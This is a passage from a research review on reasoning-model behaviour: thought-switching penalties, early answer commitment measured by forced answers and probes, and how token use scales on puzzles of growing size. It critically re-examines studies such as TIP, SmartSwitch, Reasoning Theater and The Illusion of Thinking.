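If models fail because they switch too soon, making them switch less should improve their answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with a thought-switching penalty, which they call TIP. During the first part of each thought, TIP makes words like "alternatively" less likely by subtracting a fixed amount from the raw scores that the network turns into probabilities. After trying various settings on AIME problems from 2022 and 2023, they chose to subtract 3 for the first 600 tokens of each thought. Subtracting 3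 divides the odds of a word by e³, or about 20, so a word's chance of coming next would fall from 50% to about 5%.

QwQ's accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, rose from 38.3% to 44.1%. It gained 1.5 points on GPQA Diamond and 0.6 on the hardest MATH500 problems. DeepSeek-R1 gained one point on AIME. Simply instructing DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not give up halfway lowered its accuracy by 1.4 points.

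The larger reduction in switching came with the smaller improvement. DeepSeek-R1 used 13.8 switching words per response on AIME without the penalty and 5.7 with it, yet gained only one point. QwQ's count fell from 16.1 to 13.9, and it gained nearly six points. Perhaps more of QwQ's switches were premature, but these figures aren't enough to tell.

The penalty lowered QwQ's underthinking score on AIME from 40.6 to 35.8, mostly because of how Wang and colleagues calculated the score. In these experiments they counted right answers as zero, so any method that produces more right answers lowers this version of the score. Dividing by the share of wrong answers gives 65.8 before the penalty and 64.0 after, so the responses that still failed had hardly changed.

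The penalty also discourages good switches along with bad ones. In their puzzle and planning tasks, Li and colleagues found that half of the switches marked by such words left branches that could not lead to a correct solution, so discouraging those switches keeps the model working on a dead end.

Penalties of this kind might also help a model finish within its token limit, whether or not they make it develop good ideas more fully. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes a similar penalty on a broader list of words, including "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "but", in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Accuracy barely dropped, and failures due to excessive reflection or cut-off responses fell from 86% to 37%.

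### Persisting only with promising ideas

A better test would discourage switching only when the current idea is worth pursuing. *SmartSwitch* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) introduced such a method. It detects phrases that signal a switch, such as "Alternatively", and passes the preceding thought to a process reward model, a separate model trained to rate steps of reasoning. If the rating is above 0.7, the program returns to the point before the switch and inserts a sentence telling the model that the idea seems promising and should be explored further. It does this at most three times per problem.

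The reported gains are large. On AIME 2024, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, rose from 28.9% to 40.0%. With TIP, it reached 31.3%. The 7-billion-parameter model in the same series improved from 30.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. Choosing when to intervene seemed to matter, because inserting the sentence at every switch, up to the same limit of three, lowered the small model's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 20.0% to 18.9%.

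However, the result depends heavily on the threshold. With a threshold of 0.69 or 0.71 instead of 0.70, the small model scored 30.0% on AIME 2024, so nearly all the improvement disappeared. QwQ-32B, a later version of QwQ, scored 86.7% at 0.70 but 73.3% at the other two values, below the 79.5% it scored with no intervention. In Zhang and colleagues' example responses, the ratings that triggered an intervention lie between 0.705 and 0.712, so a small change in the threshold could remove many of these interventions. They also compared the thresholds on AIME 2024 itself, so 0.70 may have done best partly by chance.

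Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 32 attempts, but they may come from single attempts. Every SmartSwitch score on AIME corresponds to a whole number of the 30 problems, which would always happen with single attempts but would rarely happen so consistently with averages over 32. If these are single attempts, the difference between 30.0% and 40.0% is three problems.

*SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses training to teach a model when to continue a thought instead of switching to another. The method looks for points where the model switched, using both tell-tale phrases and places where the model is unusually uncertain about the next token. It then gives the model the question and the thought it had abandoned, suppresses words such as "wait", "but" and "however", and lets it continue to an answer. If the answer is right, training makes the model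 more likely to write this continuation and less likely to write what it originally wrote after switching. If the answer is wrong, the method leaves the thought out of the training data.

This tests a dropped idea much more directly than asking a judge, because the same model has to finish the work. After also removing very long examples, Peng and colleagues kept only 12 to 14% of thoughts. But a successful continuation doesn't prove that the thought was useful, because the model might have done just as well from the question alone, a comparison they don't report. Their method also doesn't require the original response to have been wrong, so some of the training may just teach the model to reach the same answer in fewer words.

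They trained four models on mathematics problems and tested them on mathematics and programming. Average accuracy rose by 1.9 to 4.0 points, and the number of tokens fell by 19 to 35%. They also tested TIP, which raised accuracy by 0.05 to 1.75 points and barely changed the number of tokens. The next table compares the methods on AIME 2024, the test all three groups used.

| Model | Source | No remedy (%) | TIP (%) | Selective method (%) |
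|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Wang and colleagues | 38.3 | 44.1 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Wang and colleagues | 73.8 | 74.8 | not tested |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Zhang and colleagues | 28.9 | 31.3 | 40.0 (SmartSwitch) |
| QwQ-32B | Zhang and colleagues | 79.5 | not tested | 86.7 (SmartSwitch) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Peng and colleagues | 27.5 | 30.4 | 30.8 (SteadyThought) |
| Qwen3-8B | Peng and colleagues | 62.1 | 58.3 | 64.6 (SteadyThought) |
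| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Peng and colleagues | 60.4 | 62.5 | 64.6 (SteadyThought) |
| Qwen3-32B | Peng and colleagues | 67.1 | 67.5 | 73.8 (SteadyThought) |

SteadyThought beat the blanket penalty on all four models, but only by 0.4 points on the smallest. Its largest single gain came on programming problems, where Qwen3-8B improved from 71.8% to 83.2%. Much of that gain probably did not come from choosing the right ideas to pursue, since TIP and two other methods that suppress switching or reflection indiscriminately raised the same score to between 80.3% and 83.4%.

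Training a model to persist with its ideas could also make it persist with wrong ones. To check, Peng and colleagues had the two smaller models continue from incorrect first thoughts. After training, the share of cases in which the models recovered rose from 13.2% to 20.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and from 23.5% to 26.6% for Qwen3-8B.

The token limit makes all of these results harder to interpret. Peng and colleagues capped responses at 14,336 tokens, and untrained Qwen3-8B used 10,895 tokens on average on AIME, so some of its responses must have reached or come close to the limit. A model that learns to write less will finish within the limit more often, even if it is no better at recognising a promising idea.

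Their own example shows this happening. The problem asks for three numbers, p, q and r, that make one polynomial a factor of another. Before training, Qwen3-8B found the correct values, 6, 31 and −1, early in its response. It then checked them by several methods, became confused by an apparent contradiction, and reached the limit without giving an answer. After training, it answered correctly in 7,413 tokens. The original response failed because the model did not stop after finding the right answer, but they used it in the comparison as an example of underthinking. To isolate the benefit of persistence, researchers would have to raise the limit until both versions of the model nearly always finish.

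## Evidence from cutting the reasoning short: when the answer becomes fixed

Researchers can find out what a model would have answered partway through its reasoning by cutting the chain at many points and forcing an answer at each. Several groups did this in 2026, and most found that the forced answer often stops changing well before the model stops writing. This is early commitment, but it is harder to establish that it is also premature, because most of these studies compare the early answer with the model's own final answer rather than with the best answer it could have reached.

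### Reading an answer from unfinished reasoning

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) use the same procedure as Datta and colleagues. They cut each chain after every sentence and have the model complete the words "Therefore, the final answer is" by always choosing the most probable next token. A chain of 200 sentences yields 201 forced answers, including one with no reasoning.

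For each forced answer, Scalena and colleagues recorded the probability of its first token, as a measure of the model's confidence, and whether the answer matched the one the model gave after the full chain. A program compared the answers, so 3/2 and 1.5 counted as the same. The first token can mislead when different answers begin with the same one. If the final answer is 49, for example, a model about to answer 420 will also give a high probability to "4". They dropped the chains in which this happened, which were about 9% of the total but 51 of the 90 chains that Google's Gemma 4 wrote for AIME 2025. The results for that model and benchmark therefore come from few chains.

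Forcing an answer after every sentence takes hundreds of extra runs per chain. A probe needs less computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. To train one, researchers collect activations from many chains and label them with the answers the model eventually gave. For a question with four options, a simple probe scores each option with a learned weighted sum of the activations, then converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers then test the probe on new questions.

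Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that when such a probe read DeepSeek-R1's activations at only one token at a time, it predicted the final answer 32% of the time, barely better than chance. An attention probe, which reads all the tokens so far, was right 88% of the time, averaged over all cutting points. It learns which tokens matter and predicts the answer from a weighted average of their activations.

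A probe might compute some answers itself instead of reading them from the model. Boppana and colleagues tested for this by training a probe on random labels, and it scored 28%. This doesn't rule out the possibility, because no probe could predict random labels on new questions. Forced answers are a better check because the model produces them itself, and for the two large models in the study they show much the same pattern as the probe. Even so, the model may not be acting on the information in its activations, as the scenarios with hidden premises showed.

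### A jump at a single sentence

Scalena and colleagues tested gpt-oss-20b (a small open-weight model from OpenAI), Qwen3-14B and a 26-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 on two sets of competition mathematics, a set of logic puzzles and GPQA Diamond. In gpt-oss-20b's reasoning chains on MATH-500, confidence mostly stayed near its level without any reasoning, then jumped to nearly its final level. Across 3,119 chains, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise the commitment boundary.

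Every chain has a largest rise, so this definition would find a boundary even if confidence rose evenly. The factor of 4.6 is the evidence that the change is abrupt. The change also tends to last, since confidence after the boundary stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final levels in all the chains evaluated.

Before the boundary, the model often favoured other answers. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b's chains averaged 688 tokens if they included a confident forced answer that differed from the final one, and 306 tokens if they didn't. Separate attempts at the same problem also tended to pass through the same intermediate answers. These answers seem to be mistakes that the problem itself makes likely, and a model that stopped at one of them would have stopped too soon.

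The position of the boundary depended mainly on the model. Gemma 4 often reached it after 13 to 23% of the chain, and gpt-oss-20b after 43 to 68%. These percentages don't show which model reaches its answer in fewer tokens, because they also depend on how much each model writes afterwards. If two models find the answer after 500 tokens, and one then writes 200 more tokens checking it while the other writes 2,500, the boundary is at 71% of the first chain and 17% of the second.

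Scalena and colleagues excluded chains in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and chains in which reasoning raised the probability of the correct answer by less than 0.5. The first exclusion strengthens the result, since questions that need no reasoning can't be responsible for it. But together the exclusions remove the failures that matter most here. Nearly all the remaining chains should end correctly because of the second criterion, and a chain that settled on a wrong answer early and then defended it, as in the car-wash runs, would not qualify. So the boundary in these chains is mostly the point where the model finds the right answer, and the rest is verbose overthinking.

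### Corrupting the numbers

Scalena and colleagues tested whether the text on each side of the boundary matters by corrupting numbers in gpt-oss-20b's chains on AIME 2025. They picked a random share of the numbers, shifted each up or down by 1 to 5, and forced a new answer. In one condition, they kept only the text up to the boundary and corrupted numbers there. In the other, they kept the whole chain and corrupted only numbers after the boundary.

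| Share of numbers corrupted | Answer survives, damage before boundary (%) | Answer survives, damage after boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

The earlier text clearly matters more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. Corrupting the later text left the model with an intact copy of the reasoning that had led to the answer, while corrupting the earlier text left it with no other text to read. A fairer test would corrupt the early numbers and leave the later checking in place, which would also show whether checking can repair a mistake.

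The later text can also affect the answer. The text up to the boundary was enough by itself to produce the original answer in every chain, yet corrupting half of the later numbers changed the answer in 28% of runs. Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that the later steps have "little to no influence" on the final output describes cases where those steps agree with the answer the model already has. If the steps contained a real objection, the model might well respond to it.

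### Questions that need recall and questions that need reasoning

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from the same unfinished chain: the attention probe, a forced answer, and a second language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was given only the text. Gemini had to name the option the first model seemed likely to choose, or reply "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign. If the probe and the forced answer can identify the final answer long before Gemini can, the first model is still writing as though undecided when its answer is already available. The researchers call this performative reasoning.

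They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA Diamond usually requires several steps of reasoning. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the first token, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started out inaccurate and improved gradually.

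Boppana and colleagues measured the gap by calculating how fast each method's accuracy rose in each twentieth of the chain, then averaging the difference between the methods. A value near zero means the reader's accuracy rises about as fast as that of the probe or the forced answers.

| Model | Questions | Probe compared with reader | Forced answer compared with reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
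| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

Part of the gap comes from the reader's instructions. Boppana and colleagues told the reader to be cautious and to treat a discussion of the options as neutral, whereas the probe and forced answering always produced one of the options. The reader was therefore bound to lag somewhat. But its instructions were the same for both sets of questions, so they can't easily explain why DeepSeek-R1's gap was so much larger on MMLU-Redux.

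One DeepSeek-R1 chain, from a question about what the term "New World Order" meant, shows a large gap. The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while that probability hardly changed.

Whether a question is easy depends on the model, because a large model can recall many answers that a small one has to work out. Boppana and colleagues also trained probes on smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and ran them on MMLU-Redux. Averaged over the whole chain, the best probe predicted the final answer 55% of the time for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 73% for the 32-billion one and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1. For the smallest model, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose sharply only in the second half of the chain.

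### Task difficulty or model family

Boppana and colleagues attribute performative reasoning largely to easy questions. Scalena and colleagues note that their own results differ, with model family having a stronger effect than difficulty. Some of the disagreement comes from their choice of questions. Scalena and colleagues removed every chain whose question the model could answer without reasoning, which is the kind of question that produces the large gap on MMLU-Redux. The remaining questions all needed reasoning, so difficulty could make less difference. The figures in *Reasoning Theater* also differ between models, with a far larger gap for GPT-OSS-120B than for DeepSeek-R1 on the same GPQA Diamond questions.

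Datta and colleagues made a broader comparison, testing four Qwen3 models, and gpt-oss-20b at two effort settings, on four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions, mathematics problems with numeric answers, writing a search query, and choosing one tool from a list. The table gives the range over these six configurations.

| Task | Answer never changed (% of chains) | Changes of answer per chain | Share of tokens after the last change (%) |
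|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 50–68 | 2.2–4.3 | 35–47 |
| Numeric answer | 8–31 | 6.8–13.8 | 25–51 |
| Search query | 54–88 | 0.2–0.9 | 16–65 |
| Tool selection | 87–99 | 0.0–0.8 | 24–53 |

Whether the answer ever changes depends heavily on the task. The model with the most stable numeric answers still changed them far more often than any model changed its choice of tool. The share of tokens written after the last change doesn't show this pattern, because the ranges for the four tasks overlap. Both papers may be partly right. The kind of question may largely determine whether reasoning changes the answer, while the model's tendencies may affect how much it writes afterwards.

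The answer format also affects these figures, because a guess among four options is much more likely to match the final answer by luck than a guessed number is. The earlier finding that Qwen3-4B changed its answer in only 32% of queries depends on the mix of tasks. Tool selection makes up 1,000 of the 3,500 sampled chains, and the model almost never changed its answer there. Without those chains, the figure would be about 43%.

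Removing all reasoning lowered the accuracy of the two smallest Qwen3 models by about 60 percentage points on numeric answers and by 15 to 24 points on multiple choice. The title *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* therefore describes tool selection much better than mathematics.

When the answer last changes depends partly on how a change is defined. Datta and colleagues found that forced answers often switch for one to three sentences and then switch back. They treat these flips as noise and remove them by counting a new answer only after it has lasted for several sentences. For the largest Qwen3 model on numeric problems, this raises the share of tokens after the last change from 50.5% to 70.2%. Some flips may well be noise, but others could be brief moments when another answer was still possible.

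### What "wait" means

The two papers also seem to disagree about backtracking. Boppana and colleagues had Gemini mark the moments when the model corrected itself, had a sudden realisation or questioned its earlier reasoning. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 chains on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. These chains contained 0.020 marked moments per step, compared with 0.045 in the other chains. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. Boppana and colleagues conclude that backtracking reflects real uncertainty.

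The abstract goes further, saying that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe's reading shifts a lot. The counts don't support that, since the steadily confident chains still backtracked about half as often as the others. The confident chains probably also came from easier questions, which give a model less reason to backtrack. Backtracking and shifts in the probe's reading also didn't reliably occur close together. Depending on the model, the questions and the width of the window, one came before the other or there was no clear relation.

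Scalena and colleagues instead counted sentences opening with words such as "wait", "but" or "check", and found them about equally common before and after the commitment boundary. This is compatible with the other result. A chain with many second thoughts is more likely to come from a question the model is unsure about, but a single "wait" is weak evidence that the answer is still open at that point.

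### Sudden jumps and gradual averages

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, found more benefit from late reasoning. They cut reasoning chains from three Qwen3 models and two gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length, forced an answer, and measured the probability of each option letter. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy ranged from 30.8 to 42.3% with no reasoning and from 49.0 to 73.1% with the full chain. It rose fastest after 60% of the chain. Accuracy rose similarly on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question.

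The average can rise gradually even when individual chains jump suddenly, because the chains can jump at different points. The late gains are also consistent with gpt-oss-20b's boundaries, which fall 43 to 68% of the way through the chain. They would fit Gemma 4's early boundaries less well, but Ballon and colleagues did not test that model.

They also tested whether the content of the reasoning was responsible for the gain in accuracy, by replacing each chain with other text of the same length. The real chains raised accuracy by 18.1 to 33.1 points. Random tokens changed it by −3.9 to +4.2 points, and chains written for a different question changed it by −18.4 to +3.0. Real chains with their tokens shuffled raised it by 0.3 to 10.8 points. So the models use the reasoning they write, and most of the benefit depends on its order and meaning.

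A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it has used its reasoning correctly. Confidence rose along the chain about as much for wrong answers as for right ones, and on MMLU-Pro the difference in confidence between them shrank. On GPQA Diamond, 7 to 11% of questions were answered correctly without reasoning but incorrectly at the end of the chain.

### Wrong answers that settle early

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured the delay between settling and answering on very simple tasks. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct, for example, whether the sum of four numbers was even, and had it write five lines ending in a verdict. Before each token of the response, they calculated how probable the model considered each verdict, and took the difference between the logarithms:

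δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A value of 0 means both verdicts are equally likely. A value of 2 means "yes" is about 7.4 times as likely as "no", which gives it 88% of their combined probability. The model counts as committed at the first token where its eventual verdict leads by at least 2, provided that verdict stays ahead until it is readable.

In three versions of the even-or-odd task, the model committed 17 to 20 tokens before its verdict was readable, and every verdict was correct. In a fourth task, it had to say whether one sum of two numbers was greater than another. It committed 31 tokens before the verdict was readable, about five tokens into the response on average, so it can hardly have written out both sums first. Only 84% of these verdicts were correct.

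The wrong answers don't support the impression that haste causes errors here. In eight of them, the model committed before answering, on average 19 tokens ahead, which was later than usual for this task. Eight cases are too few for a firm conclusion, but they don't suggest that the earliest commitments are the worst. Zhang and colleagues note that δ tracks what the model will answer, not whether the answer is true. They also don't take it as proof that the later text is irrelevant.

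*The Image Still Has a Say*, a study of questions about pictures, examines only errors. The wrong option had taken a lasting lead by the midpoint in 33.8% of them, and later in the other two-thirds. A lead can also be too small to suggest that the model has settled on an answer. On average, the correct option was ahead by about two percentage points at the start (0.285 to 0.268) and behind by about the same amount after a quarter of the chain (0.266 to 0.285).

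These averages also suggest a different failure from the car-wash runs, where walking seemed to be the default. Here the model initially leaned slightly towards the right answer, and the text it wrote moved it away. Some of this shift comes from keeping only the errors, because a correct option that leads at the start must lose its lead in any chain that ends wrong. Testing whether early settling predicts failure would require knowing how often the final answer had taken the lead by the midpoint in chains that ended right.

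### Testing the step from "early" to "premature"

Many answers that settle early are not premature, because they are right. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95% preserved 97% of the model's accuracy, so more reasoning would have corrected few of its early answers.

The candidates for premature commitment are the questions that a model gets wrong at both the start and the end of its reasoning. Based on Ballon and colleagues' figures for GPQA Diamond, these make up roughly 16 to 44% of the questions, depending on the model. They include questions on which the model switched from one wrong answer to another, and questions it could not have solved however long it reasoned. This last group can be large, as on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts, where the model that Datta and colleagues tested answered only 5.2%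 correctly. Its forced answer never changed on 39% of the questions, and half of its tokens came after the last change. Nearly all of these answers were wrong, but there is no evidence that the model would have found the right ones by considering alternatives for longer.

The forced answer may also be a poor guide to where the reasoning is heading. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* demonstrates this with an experiment on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The researchers used 90 points in the model's reasoning on MATH-500 problems at which a forced answer was correct. At each point, they inserted a sentence in the model's own voice saying that it had made an error and that the correct answer should be a different number. That number was either a wrong answer the model had given to the same problem before or the whole number next to the correct one.

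The model was right in 32.2% of cases when forced to answer immediately after this false hint, and it repeated the planted number in 64.4%. When allowed to continue reasoning, it finished with the right answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as the 94.4% it achieved from the same points without the hint, and with the planted number 5.0% of the time.

In the terms of the theory section, the hint cut stop-now accuracy to 32.2% and left continue accuracy at 93.6%, so stopping there would have lowered accuracy by 61 percentage points. When forced to answer, the model probably completed the phrase with the number it had just read. When it had room to continue, it could check that number against its earlier work. A researcher who saw only the forced answers might have concluded that the model had abandoned its correct solution.

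This experiment establishes that a single forced answer, even a clear one, need not be a settled belief. It doesn't show that models usually recover from their own early mistakes, because the correct reasoning was already in the text when the hint appeared, and the hint gave no argument for the planted number. A model that misreads a question at the outset has no correct work to return to, and every later step may seem to confirm its mistake. The experiment also used one small model on mathematics problems.

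The studies that look for the last change of answer avoid part of this problem. After the hint, the forced answer would presumably have changed back as the model continued, so the last change would have come later. But this method works only on finished chains, because while a chain is running nobody can tell whether the latest change will be the last. A natural example comes from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about a Python question. The probe's confidence in one option reached 90% while the model was reasoning from the behavior of an older version of the language. At the 38th step, the model considered the newer version that the question had asked about, and both its text and the probe's reading changed. If the chain had been stopped at 90%, the model would have committed prematurely to the first option.

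Ballon and colleagues found a similar difference between answering and continuing when they passed one model's unfinished chains to another, usually stronger, model. They chose points at which the first model's forced answer was wrong. On GPQA Diamond, when given the first 20% of such a chain, the second model was right 20.8 to 34.1% of the time if it had to answer at once and 42.9 to 68.1% if it could go on reasoning. When given 80%, it was right 16.4 to 24.6% of the time if it had to answer at once and 25.5 to 50.3% if it could go on. Accuracy may have dropped because a longer stretch of wrong reasoning is harder to recover from, but the questions that the first model still had wrong after 80% of its chain were probably also harder, so the drop doesn't measure the influence of the text alone.

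Forcing an answer can also introduce errors. Qwen3-8B's measured accuracy fell over the last 10% of the chain, but Ballon and colleagues traced the drop to answer formatting rather than harmful overthinking. In 27% of the chains, the formatting of the final answer made the model more likely to reply "A" when forced. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, 69% of 160 shortened chains produced no answer unless the researchers forced one. Among the rest, the forced and unforced answers were either both right or both wrong in 85.7% of cases. This is good enough for averages over many chains, but the result for any single chain could be wrong.

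A direct test of premature commitment would start from points where a wrong answer seems to have settled. Researchers would let the model continue normally several times, then have it continue from the same points with its current answer removed or with an instruction to re-examine how it had understood the question. If the normal continuations stayed wrong but the altered ones were often right, the model had committed too soon. If both stayed wrong, it probably lacked the ability to answer correctly. The timing studies don't make this comparison, and the training experiments address whether early confidence goes with flawed reasoning.

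*The Image Still Has a Say* comes closest, though its remedy involves no further reasoning. The researchers left the written chain unchanged and regenerated only the final answer, while shifting some of the model's attention from its own text to the relevant parts of the picture. Depending on the benchmark, this corrected 7.2 to 17.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's wrong answers and made 1.4 to 3.4% of its right answers wrong. The model could therefore have avoided some of its errors. But these rates cover all its errors, so they don't show whether the ones that settled early were easier to correct than the rest.

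## Evidence from varying the amount of thinking: when more helps and when it harms

Ideally, a model would think longer as a task got harder, at least while thinking could still help. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), using puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. The reasoning models used more tokens as the puzzles grew, but only up to about the size at which they began to fail nearly every time. On larger puzzles they used fewer tokens, although they had plenty left, so they seemed to stop too soon on the puzzles that needed the most thought.

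### Puzzles that grow one step at a time

The study used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles its length. The other puzzles involved swapping two rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river without breaking rules about who may be left together, and restacking blocks. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list and marked the whole answer wrong if any move was illegal.

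Shojaee and colleagues ran each puzzle size 25 times per model, with a limit of 64,000 tokens. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same underlying network but doesn't think before answering. On small puzzles, the versions without thinking did at least as well with fewer tokens. Thinking helped on medium-sized puzzles, and on the largest ones both versions scored about zero. The fall in thinking tokens was steepest in OpenAI's o3-mini and mildest in Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

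Claude's chains of thought also changed with puzzle size. On small puzzles, the model often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium-sized puzzles, it usually tried wrong solutions first and found a correct one later. On the largest, it often fixed on an early wrong solution and never found a correct one.

### The replies

Some of the puzzles had no solution. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that six or more pairs of people cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three, yet the study counted every failure to get them across as an error. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) gives the general condition that a boat for k people works if k is at least 4 or if there are at most 2k − 1 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible sizes from their revised version. Dropping them barely affects the conclusion,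 because most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Lawsen also objected that the answers were too long to write. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves that 12 disks require, but not for the 8,191 that 13 require. Shojaee and colleagues also removed the sizes above 12. But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and the list for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen accepts this and suggests that models choose to cut the list short. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would be stopping too soon while writing the answer, rather than while thinking about it.

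The position of the errors suggests that abbreviating the list of moves was not the main cause. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around the 40th or 50th of 255. A model that only abbreviated its list would leave it unfinished, but the moves it wrote would be legal.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. This result is consistent with the original study, in which accuracy hardly improved when Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt. The models apparently knew the method already but couldn't carry out hundreds of steps by hand without a mistake. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, found the same weakness in twelve models on puzzles about rearranging items. The models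 solved 17 to 42% of the puzzles with reasoning alone and 76 to 94% with tools such as a program interpreter.

A sudden collapse in accuracy therefore doesn't require a sudden change in how a model reasons. Suppose it gets each move right 99% of the time, whatever the size of the puzzle. Its chance of a perfect list is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list (%) |
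|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 |
| 6 | 63 | 53 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6 |

Real models are less regular than this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made over 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before the 50th move with 12. Setting the sampling temperature to zero, so that DeepSeek-R1 always wrote its most probable token, didn't prevent the collapse. Random token choice is therefore not the main source of the errors, but a small error rate at each step would still be enough to produce most of the curve.

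### Was the shorter thinking premature?

The slips explain why accuracy falls, but not why the models thought less. The models stopped too soon only if thinking longer would have helped, and Shojaee and colleagues didn't make them think longer. Guo and colleagues used prompts that encouraged longer reasoning on their own puzzles, and accuracy rose by only 0.8 percentage points. If the same holds for the Tower of Hanoi, a model that stops early on ten disks loses almost no accuracy and saves tokens.

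*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* interprets the drop in tokens as a sign that the models implicitly recognized that they could not finish. This is possible, but the number of tokens alone can't confirm it. A model that recognized its limits could also have done something better than stop or continue, such as write the program that Lawsen asked for.

### Whether later models still do it

Some models think less on harder problems. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) introduced HorizonMath, a set of 113 mathematics problems, nearly all unsolved when the researchers chose them. They sorted the problems into levels using their own estimate of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro used fewer tokens on the harder levels, even at their highest effort settings. GPT-5.4 Pro's token use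 rose and then fell as the levels got harder.

It is hard to tell how much this hurt their results, since nobody knows how much thought an unsolved problem needs. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved six previously open problems, including three at the middle of the three unsolved levels, where the other models solved none. That doesn't prove that Claude or Gemini would have solved them with more time, because GPT-5.6 Sol may be better at mathematics.

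DeepSeek V3.2 behaved differently on the spatial puzzles in *TopoBench*. In 900 chains of thought, it never openly gave up before 22,305 tokens, and the chains where it gave up were on average 1.23 times as long as its other failed chains. The model seems to give up near the end of its resources rather than early, though harder puzzles may cause it both to write longer chains and to give up more often.

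*Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) provides the best example of a model matching its thinking to the task. It tested GPT-5.2 on simple tasks of adjustable size. On tasks that require reasoning, such as deciding which of two symbols is in the majority, the model's token use grew in proportion to input length and its accuracy stayed nearly perfect. On tasks it could do without reasoning, such as finding the largest number, it didn't use more tokens on longer inputs. However, the tasks never became hard enough for GPT-5.2 to fail, so they don't show what it would do near its limit.

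Newer models show the same collapse in accuracy. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles. Accuracy dropped abruptly beyond a certain puzzle size, often by more than half, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. They take the abrupt drop as a sign that models match patterns instead of following an algorithm. This doesn't follow for puzzles like the Tower of Hanoi, because a model that executed the algorithm with a small error rate would fail just as abruptly, as the arithmetic above shows.

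### Losing a correct answer

On the small puzzles, Claude kept exploring after finding a solution. This usually just wastes tokens, but it can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often that happens in five models that reason about pictures. They divided each chain of thought at its line breaks and forced the model to answer before the first line and after every line. Then they calculated how accurate the model would have been if it had always stopped at the first point where its forced answer was right. This stopping rule is an oracle, which nobody can use in practice because it needs the answer key.

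The oracle beat the full chains by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The largest improvement is given as 21% in the abstract, but the text includes one of 23.3 points, for the R1-VL model on a set of visual mathematics problems. The table shows some of the results in per cent. AI2D consists of questions about diagrams, VMCBench of multiple-choice questions about images, and MathVerse of visual mathematics problems.

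| Model | Questions | No reasoning | Full chain | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker | AI2D | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| R1-VL | AI2D | 79.6 | 80.3 | 88.1 |
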